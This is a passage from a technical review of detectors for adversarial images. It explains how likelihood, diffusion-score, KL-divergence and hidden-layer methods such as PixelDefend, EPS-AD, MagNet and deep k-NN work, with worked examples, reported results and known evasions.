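If 11 of 999 training images are no more probable than the new image, the p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012, and an operator who flags everything below 0.05 would flag the new image. If 400 were no more probable, the p-value would be 0.401 and the image would pass.

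P-values are attractive because their threshold has a direct meaning. If new clean images behave like the training images, their p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a cut-off at 0.05 wrongly flags 5% of them. A network that had partly memorised its training set would give new clean images lower probabilities, so their p-values would bunch near zero and the same cut-off would wrongly flag more than 5%. Song and colleagues found an almost even spread on CIFAR-10 test images.

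They then attacked a ResNet, a common image classifier, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. The PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the ResNet. The p-values separated clean images from FGSM and BIM examples especially well. The separation was weaker for DeepFool and for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which look for smaller changes, but the p-values were still clearly lower than for clean images. Song and colleagues show these results as curves across all thresholds rather than as a single detection rate.

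Random noise of the same maximum size also lowered the likelihoods, but the ResNet still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92% of clean ones. The p-value measures how far an image departs from the clean data, and not every departure causes the classifier to mislabel the image.

Song and colleagues also used the PixelCNN to repair images, a method called PixelDefend. It replaces each value in the image in turn with the most probable one within a fixed distance, which was 16 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. Combined with a classifier trained on adversarial examples, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack to 70%, from 32% for the best earlier defence. It processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card.

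The PixelDefend paper expressed doubt that an attacker could attack the whole system end to end. Gradients vanished in the PixelCNN, and ten hours of computing produced 100 attack images that all failed. A few months later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, presented an attack that works. With changes of up to 8 brightness levels, it cut the accuracy of a classifier behind PixelDefend to 9%. The attack targeted the repair step and not the p-value test, but both rely on the same PixelCNN, and the difficulty of computing its gradients gave little protection.

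### When unfamiliar images get high likelihoods

Song and colleagues noticed that the PixelCNN easily detects changes that make an image less probable but tends to miss changes that make it more probable. This matters because unfamiliar inputs do not always have a low likelihood, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*

Three types of generative model, including the PixelCNN, were trained on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of things such as dogs, trucks and horses. When tested on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, all three gave the house numbers a *higher* likelihood than the pictures they had trained on. A detector that flags low likelihoods would therefore have accepted the house numbers.

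Serrà and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute much of the effect to image complexity. Simple images get high likelihoods because their pixel values are easy to predict, whatever they show, and a close-up of a house number is usually simpler than a photograph of a horse. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of complexity. The experimenters start with random noise, average neighbouring pixels, scale the result back to its original size, and repeat. The likelihood tends to rise as the images get simpler, even though they never come to resemble the training data.

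Serrà and colleagues correct for this by compressing the image with an ordinary image compressor. The size of the compressed file, in bits per dimension, is a measure of complexity L(x), and the corrected score is

S(x) = BPD(x) − L(x)

A model trained on animals might need 3.5 bits per dimension to encode an image of a horse and only 2.5 for a house number, which makes the house number look more familiar. If a general-purpose compressor needs 5.0 bits per dimension for the horse and 3.0 for the house number, subtracting these from the model's figures gives scores of −1.5 for the horse and −0.5 for the house number. The horse now has the lower, less suspicious score because the model beats the compressor by more on that image.

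A second explanation applies even to a perfect model. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that result would look suspicious because nearly all real sequences have around 60 heads. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose that clean images similarly have typical likelihoods, which need not be the highest. Their test checks whether a likelihood is typical of clean data, so it can flag values that are too high as well as too low. It detected the unfamiliar datasets in several, but not all, of the difficult cases from their earlier work.

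These findings concern images unlike the training data, whereas an adversarial example is almost identical to a normal image. They therefore don't refute the PixelDefend test, which did separate attacked images from clean ones, but they do show a weakness in it. The p-value compares an image with all the training images, so a simple image starts with a high rank and can lose a lot of likelihood before it looks unusual. For example, if an image of an aeroplane against a clear sky has 2.0 bits per dimension and the median training image has 3.0, an attack that raises the aeroplane image to 2.6 makes it vastly less probable but leaves its p-value above 0.5. The bias towards simple images also suggests that an informed attacker could smooth the background while altering the object, to regain the likelihood lost in the attack.

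### Classifiers that model the image

MagNet and PixelDefend bolt a generative model onto an ordinary classifier, so an attacker may find images that the two networks treat differently. Li and colleagues use a single model for both jobs. Their generative classifier learns how probable an image x is together with each label y, and derives its prediction from these joint probabilities by Bayes' rule:

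p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x, y) over all labels

An ordinary classifier outputs only p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. Suppose the values of log p(x, y) for "cat" and "dog" are −2,000 and −2,003 for one image, and −5,000 and −5,003 for another. The classifier gives both images a 95% probability of "cat", because that probability depends only on the difference between the two values, which is 3 in each case. But the second image is far less probable under either label, and a detector can use that information.

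Li and colleagues define two scores of this kind. The marginal score is −log p(x), which is high for an image that fits no class. The logit score is −log p(x, ŷ), where ŷ is the predicted label, and it has a separate threshold for each label. The predicted label has the largest joint probability, so with ten classes p(x) is at most ten times p(x, ŷ), and the two scores differ by at most log 10, or about 2.3. That difference is negligible when the scores are in the thousands, so any practical difference between them comes mostly from the separate thresholds. A third score compares the prediction vector with the average for its class.

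In principle, this design leaves the attacker few options. To have a cat image classified as a dog, the attacker must make the image at least as probable with the label "dog" as with "cat". If both probabilities are low, the image fits neither class and the first two scores flag it. If both are high, the image looks like something between a cat and a dog, and the prediction is uncertain. This reasoning holds if the model has learned the true probabilities.

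On MNIST the results fit the argument fairly well. Li and colleagues set the detection thresholds to flag 5% of clean training images, and assumed the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. The generative classifiers detected FGSM examples once the changes reached 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, when they were easily visible. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced many digits that a person would also find ambiguous. A moderate setting of this attack worked best, because weaker settings fooled the classifier less often and stronger ones were easier to detect.

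Li and colleagues had more difficulty with photographs. The two generative classifiers they tried on the full CIFAR-10 labelled fewer than half of the clean images correctly, so they moved to an easier task, telling aeroplanes from frogs, where clean accuracy was above 90%. But the marginal and logit scores missed FGSM attacks that changed pixels by 0.1 (about 25 brightness levels), even though these changes were visible and usually fooled the classifier. Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is their model's pixel-by-pixel measure of error, which may suit natural images poorly.

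The generative classifier worked better when trained on the internal features of a VGG16 network, which had 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, instead of on pixels. Its clean accuracy on all ten classes was about 90%, and the logit score detected attacks much better than it had on aeroplanes and frogs. The drawback is that the detector now models only the features VGG16 extracts, not the images themselves.

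An attack on the classifier and the detector together lowered the detection rate but also fooled the classifier less often. Li and colleagues do not claim that the approach would withstand every attack.

Detection adds little computation, since the scores are by-products of classification. Classification itself takes more computation than usual, because the model has to estimate a probability for every label. Li and colleagues draw 10 random samples per label, or 100 for a ten-class problem. They contrast this with a similar method by Schott and colleagues, which needs thousands of samples and tens of optimisation steps for each image and label.

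### Diffusion models and the score

Newer detectors use diffusion models, as do many image generators. Training gradually adds random noise to clean images and teaches a network to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step.

For detection, the useful by-product is the *score*, which in this literature doesn't mean a detection score. It is the gradient of the log-probability, ∇ log pₜ(x), at noise level t. It shows how to change an image so that its probability rises fastest. As *EigenScore* (2025) explains, a result called Tweedie's formula connects it to denoising. In the simplest kind of diffusion model,

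score = (denoised image − noisy image) / σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The score is long when the network would make a large correction, and short when the image already lies where clean images are common. If clean data followed a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the score at x would be −x, so a point at 3 would have a score three times as long as a point at 1.

An obvious way to detect an attack is to flag images whose score has a large norm. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) traces this idea to Yoon and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that the norm separates adversarial examples from clean ones. *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found this separation unreliable. Most adversarial images have larger score norms than clean ones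 at the same noise level, but the two groups overlap at every level, and the result depends heavily on which level the designer picks.

Their remedy is to average. Their detector, EPS-AD, works as follows.

1. Add noise to the image at each of the first T levels, out of 1,000. They use T = 20 on CIFAR-10 and T = 50 on ImageNet.
2. Compute the score at each level with a ready-made diffusion model, and average the results. This gives the expected perturbation score S(x), a vector with as many entries as the image.
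3. Do the same for a set of clean images.
4. Measure how similar the new vector is to the clean ones, and flag the image if the similarity is low.

For the last step they use the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of data. For a single test image x̃ and n clean images, and with a common choice of similarity function k, it comes down to

detection score = constant − (2/n) · Σ k(S(xᵢ), S(x̃))

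where k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²) is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones (σ here sets how quickly the similarity falls off). Comparing whole vectors uses their direction as well as their length.

Zhang and colleagues justify averaging over noise levels with a calculation for bell-shaped data. As the noise grows, the shift that an attack causes in the score shrinks, but so does the natural variation between clean images. No single level is clearly best, so averaging is safer than guessing one.

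EPS-AD is almost perfect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 brightness levels, its AUC was 1.0000 on all twelve attacks. However, it is not an unsupervised detector, because it replaces the simple similarity function with one that contains a neural network and is trained on 10,000 clean images and 20,000 adversarial examples from two versions of FGSM. The training data included no examples of the other attacks.

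Two simpler detectors in the same experiments come closer to using only clean data. One takes the norm of the score at a single noise level, and the other the norm of the average S(x). The table shows their AUC on ImageNet.

| Attack | Largest change (levels) | Single score, norm | Average score, norm | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
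| BIM | 4 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FGSM | 1 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 1 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| BIM | 1 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

At 4 levels, averaging helps a lot, and the clean-data version nearly matches EPS-AD on three of these attacks. At 1 level, both norms are only slightly better than guessing, so nearly all of EPS-AD's success must come from the direction of the vectors and the similarity function it learned from attacks. The gap is narrow on the smaller images of CIFAR-10, where the norm of the average score had an AUC of at least 0.98 on every attack at 4 levels.

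Even the two norms depend partly on attack data, because Zhang and colleagues report them at the noise levels that worked best against an FGSM attack. On ImageNet, the single-score norm's AUC varied widely with the noise level, from 0.48 at level 1 to 0.88 at level 20 and 0.60 at level 100. The norm of the average was steadier from level 20 upwards, but with only the first level its AUC was 0.22, so the attacked images usually looked less suspicious than the clean ones. The attacks were also fairly mild, since the iterative ones ran for only five steps.

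Diffusion-based detection is slow because the network runs once for every noise level. On one graphics card, EPS-AD took 0.043 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 2.369 seconds on ImageNet. LID, the supervised detector that uses distances between neighbours, took 0.012 and 0.020 seconds. A service that receives ten ImageNet-sized pictures a second would need about 24 cards to run EPS-AD. Using 20 noise levels instead of 50 cut the time to about one second, with an AUC of 0.99 on the attack Zhang and colleagues used for this test. Halving the image's width and height cut the time to 0.78 seconds with almost no loss in detection performance. The diffusion model need not be trained on exactly the same kind of data, since one trained on ImageNet also worked well for CIFAR-10.

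### Informed attackers and newer detectors

Zhang and colleagues also tested a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 that included the detection score. As the attack gave more weight to evading the detector, the AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.92, and the share of images that fooled the classifier fell from 96% to 4%. They conclude that an image can't easily fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, are less confident, and write that diffusion-based detection is vulnerable to adaptive attacks that use diffusion models.

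*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a different kind of system, a world model that generates video frames of what may happen next and uses them to choose its actions. The attack corrupts these frames. The detector measures how strongly the system's own denoising network would correct them at low noise levels, so it needs no second model or clean examples for comparison. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 62% of attacks at the smallest budget and 100% at budgets two and four times as large. Simple statistics such as the largest value in the data did no better than chance.

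When the attacker included the detector's score in the attack, the detector's AUC fell below 0.5, which is worse than chance. The measured corruption also fell, from 0.279 to 0.064. The paper counts this as a successful defence because the attacker could evade the detector only by doing much less damage. Whether the remaining corruption, about a quarter of the original, is harmless depends on what the system controls.

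Other recent work, on detecting unfamiliar images rather than attacks, suggests that diffusion models inherit some of the older problems. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that image complexity strongly affects these models' likelihoods, especially the part that comes from low noise levels, which the attack detectors use. *EigenScore* reports that in a test with CIFAR-100, likelihoods and score-based measures still overlap substantially between familiar and unfamiliar images. Its own method measures how the denoiser's uncertainty varies across the image. In a later comparison on 12 pairs of datasets, it reached an average AUC of 0.838, while *DUO* (2026), a newer diffusion-based detector, reached 0.897. Both are good results for a hard problem, but an AUC of 0.897 means that, given a familiar image and an unfamiliar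 one, the detector ranks them the wrong way round about one time in ten.

Attackers can also use generative models. According to *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024), attacks such as Diff-PGD use them to make adversarial images that look more natural and are harder for current detectors to catch. These attacks directly target the assumption behind generative detection methods that adversarial images lie away from the clean data, since a diffusion model that can measure an image's distance from the clean data can also help an attacker reduce it.

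## How is KL divergence used to detect an attack?

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To detect attacks with it, a designer chooses two distributions to compare and uses the divergence between them as a detection score, much as feature squeezing uses L1 distance. Designers have compared a network's prediction with a uniform distribution over all classes, its prediction for an image with its prediction for the image's reconstruction, and its prediction with an estimate drawn from its hidden layers.

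### KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same classes,

D(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Each class contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by its probability under P. The total is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. All values below use natural logarithms.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), then D(P‖Q) is 0.37 but D(Q‖P) is 0.51. The L1 distance between two prediction vectors can't exceed 2, but KL grows without limit as Qᵢ approaches zero for any class i that has some probability under P.

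Jensen-Shannon divergence removes both problems by comparing P and Q with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Swapping P and Q leaves the Jensen–Shannon divergence unchanged. Since Mᵢ is at least half of Pᵢ and half of Qᵢ, neither Pᵢ/Mᵢ nor Qᵢ/Mᵢ can exceed 2, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. For the two distributions above, it is 0.10.

A simpler way to get a symmetric measure is to average D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P). *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) does this to compare the average hidden-layer features of two sets of images. The averaged divergence still has no upper limit.

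### Distance from a uniform prediction

One of the earliest uses needs only the prediction vector. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, compare the prediction p with the uniform distribution u, which gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C. The formula then simplifies:

D(p‖u) = Σ pᵢ log(C · pᵢ) = log C − H(p)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the prediction, so this KL score measures the classifier's confidence. With ten classes, it ranges from 0 for an even spread to 2.30 for complete certainty. A prediction that gives one class 99% and divides the rest equally scores 2.22. If the top class gets 50% instead, the score is 0.51.

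Clean images tend to have a larger divergence than adversarial ones, so the detector must flag low values. Hendrycks and Gimpel reason that stopping an attack once the wrong class reaches about 50% probability leaves the classifier less certain than it usually is on clean images. Wiyatno and colleagues write that the test detected FGSM and BIM on an MNIST classifier, but that it suits attacks that don't take the output distribution into account. An attack that continues past that 50% level can evade the test by making the classifier confident in the wrong label, as BIM and PGD did in Capelli and colleagues' experiments.

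In the appendix that describes the test, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how hard it is to evade. They attacked CIFAR-10 images while forcing the divergence to stay close to its average for clean images. Without that constraint, the attack always succeeded, with an average L2 change of 0.43. When the divergence had to stay within one standard deviation of the clean average, the attack succeeded on 83% of images and the average change grew to 1.38. When it had to stay within a quarter of a standard deviation, the attack succeeded on 70%, with an average change of 2.82.

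The constraint therefore made the changes three to seven times larger in these two tests, but most attacks still worked. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge that attackers can already bypass the detector, and suggest combining several detectors so that evading them all requires conspicuous changes.

### Predictions for an image and its reconstruction

In MagNet's second test, Meng and Chen compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between f(x), the prediction for the image, and f(ae(x)), the prediction for the autoencoder's reconstruction.

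Meng and Chen found a numerical problem with very confident predictions. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. When one logit is much larger than the others, its class gets a probability of almost 1. The same class often gets almost 1 for the reconstruction too, so the divergence is tiny even if the other logits have changed a lot.

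Their remedy is to divide every logit lᵢ by a temperature T greater than 1:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ / T) / Σ exp(lⱼ / T)

Suppose the logits are (20, 5, 0) for an image and (20, 12, 0) for its reconstruction. At T = 1, both predictions give the first class more than 99.9%, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.0001. Raising T to 10 makes the change in the second logit more visible in the score. The predictions become (0.74, 0.16, 0.10) and (0.63, 0.28, 0.09), and the divergence rises to about 0.01.

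On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen ran this test at temperatures of 10 and 40, each with a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. They didn't use it on MNIST, where reconstruction error was enough. Lower temperatures worked better against Carlini and Wagner's attack at low confidence settings and higher temperatures worked better at high ones, so no single temperature is best for a designer who doesn't know which attack to expect.

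Other detectors apply KL to different pairs of predictions. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) compares predictions for an image and for transformed copies, such as its mirror image. The predictions fluctuate when the classifier is wrong for any reason, so the score flags ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. *Less is More* (2018) compares the original model's prediction for an image with that of a model trained on a culled training set. It reports that this comparison catches nearly all adversarial examples but is less reliable when the changes to the image are very small. The more recent *KoALA* pairs KL with an L0 measure and checks whether the two lead to the same label.

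### Training an autoencoder to match predictions

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argue that copying pixels, as MagNet's autoencoder learns to do, is the wrong goal for a detector. An attacker tries to make a small change in the pixels that has a large effect on the prediction, so they train the autoencoder on the prediction. Its training loss is

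D(M(x) ‖ M(AE(x)))

where M is the classifier, which stays fixed, and AE(x) is the reconstruction. Training needs only clean images and the classifier's outputs, with no class labels and no attacks. After training, the same divergence serves as the detection score.

The loss doesn't require the reconstruction to look like the original. In Vacanti and Van Looveren's examples, reconstructions of attacked photographs look like noise to a person, but the classifier labels them correctly. Their explanation is that an attacker fits the perturbation to the classifier's behaviour close to x, while the reconstruction lies in a different region of image space, where the perturbation doesn't mislead the classifier.

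The training loss made a large difference on photographs. After Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 classifier correctly labelled 80% of the reconstructions from the KL-trained autoencoder, compared with 17% from one trained on pixel error. On MNIST, accuracy was close to 99% with both autoencoders. These figures measure how well the autoencoders repair images, not how well they detect attacks.

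The table gives the AUC of the KL score for detection. SLIDE is an iterative attack under the L1 norm that changes only the pixels with the largest gradients. In the last two columns, the attacker knows the autoencoder and tries to make the classifier mislabel the reconstruction.

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, unaware | SLIDE, unaware | Carlini–Wagner, informed | SLIDE, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
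| MNIST | 0.999 | 0.999 | above 0.97 | above 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.854 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.888 | 0.767 | 0.727 |

The informed attacks are weaker tests of the detector than they seem. On CIFAR-10, they made the classifier mislabel almost every reconstruction, but it still labelled 91% to 92% of the attacked images themselves correctly. When an image is labelled correctly and its reconstruction is not, the two predictions conflict, and the score measures that conflict. A more dangerous attacker would try to get the same wrong label for both, but these experiments did not test that.

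Vacanti and Van Looveren also use a temperature, but to sharpen predictions rather than flatten them as MagNet does. On CIFAR-10 they set T = 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, so (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) becomes (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). The classifier is less certain on CIFAR-10 than on the simpler datasets, and sharper predictions give the autoencoder a clearer target to learn from. This raised the accuracy on reconstructions by about one percentage point. They report that 0.5 worked best for the strong attacks, so they evidently used attacked images to choose it. Matching predictions from a hidden layer as well added one to two points over the basic method.

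Seldon, the software company where both authors worked, offers the detector in an open-source library called Alibi Detect. An engineer supplies a classifier, an autoencoder and clean training images, then sets the threshold at a percentile of the scores. The default in the source code is the 99th percentile. Seldon's *Adversarial Auto-Encoder* guide suggests that a lower percentile, such as the 95th, may be better even if every image is clean. The classifier may have mislabelled some of those images, and they get a high score if the reconstruction recovers features of the right class.

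Alibi Detect's worked example *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10* sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the KL scores for clean images, which is 2.6722. If the classifier is almost certain about the original image, the KL score is roughly −log q, where q is the probability it gives the same class for the reconstruction. The detector then raises an alarm when q falls below about 7%. One clean image in twenty exceeds the threshold, so the autoencoder fails badly on a noticeable minority of ordinary photographs.

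The score also responds to blur, sensor noise and other benign corruptions, mostly when they cause the classifier to make a mistake. Vacanti and Van Looveren tested images from CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Images whose predicted label had changed from right to wrong had average scores 2.9 to 5.9 times as high as those whose label had not changed. An operator could use high scores to find images the classifier is likely to get wrong, but couldn't tell from the score alone whether an attacker was responsible.

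### Comparing the network with a model of its hidden layer

Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, use KL divergence without reconstructing or transforming the image. They start from the idea that an attacked picture of a cat still looks like a cat. If the classifier calls it a dog, the activations in a hidden layer should be unusual for a dog and suspiciously normal for some other class. They call these two signs "too atypical" and "too typical".

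The basic detector works as follows.

1. Run the clean training images through the network and, for each class c, fit a density model f(z | c) to the activations z of a hidden layer.
2. For a new image, note the class c* that the network predicts.
3. Find the most likely alternative: the class s, other than c*, with the largest f(z | s). This is the detector's guess at the true class.
4. Scale the densities f(z | c*) and f(z | s) so that they add up to 1. Call the result P.
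5. Scale the network's own probabilities for c* and s in the same way. Call the result Q.
6. Flag the image if D(P‖Q) exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the network gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 5%, so that Q = (0.947, 0.053). If the activations are four times as likely under the cat model as under the dog model, P = (0.2, 0.8) and the score is 1.87. If they are nine times as likely under the dog model, P = (0.9, 0.1) and the score is only 0.02.

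The two densities are scaled to add up to 1, so the score depends only on their ratio. Activations that are extremely unlikely for both dogs and cats can still get a low score if the ratio agrees with the network. "Too atypical" therefore means atypical compared with the alternative class, and the basic statistic could miss an image that resembles neither a dog nor a cat.

Miller and colleagues put the density estimate first in the KL divergence because they think it reflects the real uncertainty better than the network's output does. In their experiments, this order detected attacks better than the reverse order and slightly better than a symmetric version.

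They also built a version of the detector that computes the score at several layers and takes the largest. Another version averages over all possible true classes and divides each score by how often the classifier normally confuses that pair of classes. If the classifier often mistakes cats for dogs but almost never mistakes frogs for trucks, this raises the score for a frog labelled a truck much more than for a cat labelled a dog. Their preferred version models every pair of features in a layer separately, because a model of the whole layer can miss a few odd activations. A layer with 400 features has 79,800 such pairs.

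The table shows the AUC for FGSM attacks by an attacker who knows only the classifier. The first row shows results for an earlier detector by Feinman and colleagues, which uses only the density of the predicted class.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the predicted class only | 0.975 | 0.827 |
| Basic KL score, similar density model | 0.970 | 0.829 |
| Largest KL score over several layers | not reported | 0.876 |
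| Several layers, weighted by class confusion | 0.989 | 0.924 |
| Pairs of features | not reported | 0.927 |

With similar density models, switching to the KL score made almost no difference on either dataset. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came with the extra layers and the confusion weights. A better density model helped on MNIST, where the basic KL score reached an AUC of 0.992 with a mixture of Gaussians. When Miller and colleagues added noise to some of the MNIST test images but not to the training images, the KL score had a clear advantage, with an AUC of 0.92 against 0.78 for the predicted-class density. This may be because noise can make activations unusual for the predicted class without making them typical of another class.

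JSMA, which changes a few pixels drastically, was a harder test. On MNIST, the version weighted by class confusion had an AUC of 0.940, lower than the 0.97 achieved by counting the separate white regions in the image. Counting works because a normal digit usually consists of one white region, and JSMA scatters isolated white dots around it. The version that models pairs of features did better than either, with an AUC of 0.989.

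Against Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on CIFAR-10, the feature-pair version had an AUC of 0.911. It caught 81% of attacks at a false positive rate of 12%, and 96% at a rate of 28%. It also flagged clean images more often when the network had mislabelled them, flagging 19% of these at the threshold where the overall false positive rate was 12%.

Miller and colleagues also built an attack that targets both the classifier and the detector. With the detector's false positive rate at 14%, at most about 25% of attempts fooled the classifier and escaped detection. But the attack searched one pixel at a time in fixed steps of 0.05, and accepted a change only if it immediately improved the result. An attacker with a better search method might succeed more often.

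### When tiny probabilities dominate the score

KL divergence has no upper limit, which can make a detector unstable. Suppose the prediction for an image is p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the prediction for its reconstruction is q = (0.98, 0.0199, 0.0001). The L1 distance is about 0.02 and the KL divergence D(p‖q) is about 0.04. If the last entry of q drops to 0.00000001 and the second entry rises by the same amount, no probability changes by more than 0.0001 and the L1 distance is still about 0.02, but the KL divergence more than triples to 0.13.

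Nearly all of the new value comes from the last class, which contributes 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.00000001) ≈ 0.138. Every further tenfold drop in that entry of q adds 0.023. Softmax readily produces such small probabilities, because lowering a class's logit by 2.3 makes its probability about ten times smaller. A slight disturbance to the image can therefore change the KL score noticeably without affecting the predicted label or any probability that matters to the user.

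The usual remedies are Jensen-Shannon divergence, temperature scaling, and clipping, which replaces probabilities below a set floor with that floor. The table shows the effect of each on the same example.

| Measure | Last entry of q is 0.0001 | Last entry of q is 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| KL | 0.039 | 0.131 |
| KL, clipped at 0.0000001 | 0.039 | 0.108 |
| KL, clipped at 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
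| Jensen-Shannon | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| KL, T = 10 for both predictions | 0.023 | 0.157 |
| Jensen-Shannon, T = 10 for both | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| KL, T = 0.5 for p only | 0.019 | 0.020 |

Clipping small probabilities to a minimum value, or floor, stabilizes the score only if the floor is high enough. Alibi Detect computes its score with the KL function in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, which clips probabilities at 0.0000001. This floor prevents infinite values and caps the divergence at about 16, but it barely reduces the instability in this example. A floor of 0.001 removes the instability but also discards any information in probabilities below that level.

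Jensen-Shannon divergence is stable here because the average of the two predictions can't be tiny unless both are. A high temperature gives unlikely classes more weight, which worsens KL divergence's instability but solves MagNet's opposite problem, a score too small to reveal changes among those classes. MagNet combines a high temperature with Jensen-Shannon divergence, and in this example the resulting score rises about sixfold. Miller and colleagues object to MagNet's temperatures because they are hard to set without examples of attacks.

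The low temperature that Vacanti and Van Looveren use has the opposite effect. The Seldon code applies it only to the prediction for the original image, which takes the place of p, so unlikely classes get almost no weight. A score of zero also no longer means that the two predictions are identical. If the classifier predicts (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for both the image and its reconstruction, the score is 0.13 because the code sharpens only the first prediction.

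Miller and colleagues' statistic is vulnerable to this instability because the network's prediction is in the second position. The clean dog image, whose activations are nine times as likely under the dog model as under the cat model, scored 0.02. If the network had given "cat" a probability of only one in a billion, the image would have scored 1.75, almost as high as the attacked image's 1.87. Dividing by the confusion rate creates a similar risk when the classifier has never confused a pair of classes, and Miller and colleagues replace those zero rates with small values.

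## What other signals can be learned from clean data?

An attack that changes a classifier's prediction must also change the activations in at least some of its hidden layers. Miller and colleagues used those activations to estimate which class an image resembles, and compared the estimate with the network's output. Other detectors measure how common the activations are among clean images, or how activations change from one layer to the next. Two detectors from 2026 work differently. One tests a batch of inputs together, and the other measures images with a separate pretrained model and needs no access to the classifier.

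### How common are the activations?

I-defender (Zheng and Hong, 2018) fits a separate probability model for each class to the hidden activations of clean images. It flags a new image if its activations are too improbable for the class the network predicts. It can therefore catch an image that resembles no class, unlike Miller and colleagues' basic score.

The model is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves:

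p(h | c) = Σ πᵢ N(h; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Here h is the vector of activations and c is the class. Each bell curve N has a weight πᵢ, a centre μᵢ and a covariance matrix Σᵢ, which describes its spread. A class may need several curves because its images can form several clusters. For example, one activation might be near −2 for tabby cats and near +2 for black cats, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. A single curve fitted to all the cats would peak at 0, where there are almost no cats. A mixture of two curves would make an activation of 0 about 1,500 times less probable than one of 2.

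Deep k-nearest neighbours (deep k-NN), which Papernot and McDaniel introduced in 2018, stores the activations of clean training images at several layers. It doesn't assume that the distribution of these activations has any particular shape.

1. At each layer, find the k stored images whose activations are closest to those of the new image.
2. For each possible label, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label.
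3. Compare this count with the counts for a calibration set of clean images and their true labels. The label's p-value is the share of calibration images with a count at least as high.
4. Take the label with the highest p-value, and flag the image if even that p-value is low.

With ten neighbours at each of five layers, an attacked image of a cat might have mostly cats as neighbours in the early layers and mostly dogs in the later ones. "Dog" might then have the highest p-value, even though 20 of the 50 neighbours have other labels. If only 12 of 1,000 calibration images have 20 or more neighbours with a different label from the image's own, the p-value for "dog" is 0.012.

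Published results for deep k-NN are mixed. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports AUCs between 0.51 and 0.62 for five attacks on CIFAR-10, little better than guessing. On ImageNet, the AUC was 0.89 for FGSM, 0.78 for PGD and 0.69 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The poor results may arise because a strong attack moves the later activations so far into the wrong class that most of their neighbours have the wrong label too.

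Sources also disagree about whether the method is unsupervised. Yun and colleagues list it among the detectors that need attack data, while *Pulling Back the Curtain* calls it fully unsupervised. The "fully unsupervised" label fits the procedure above, which uses only clean images.

### Checks at several layers

Network invariant checking (NIC), which Ma, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, fits one-class models to a network's layers. A one-class model learns a boundary around clean examples without seeing any others. NIC uses one-class support vector machines, whose score has the form

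g(z) = Σ αᵢ k(zᵢ, z) − ρ

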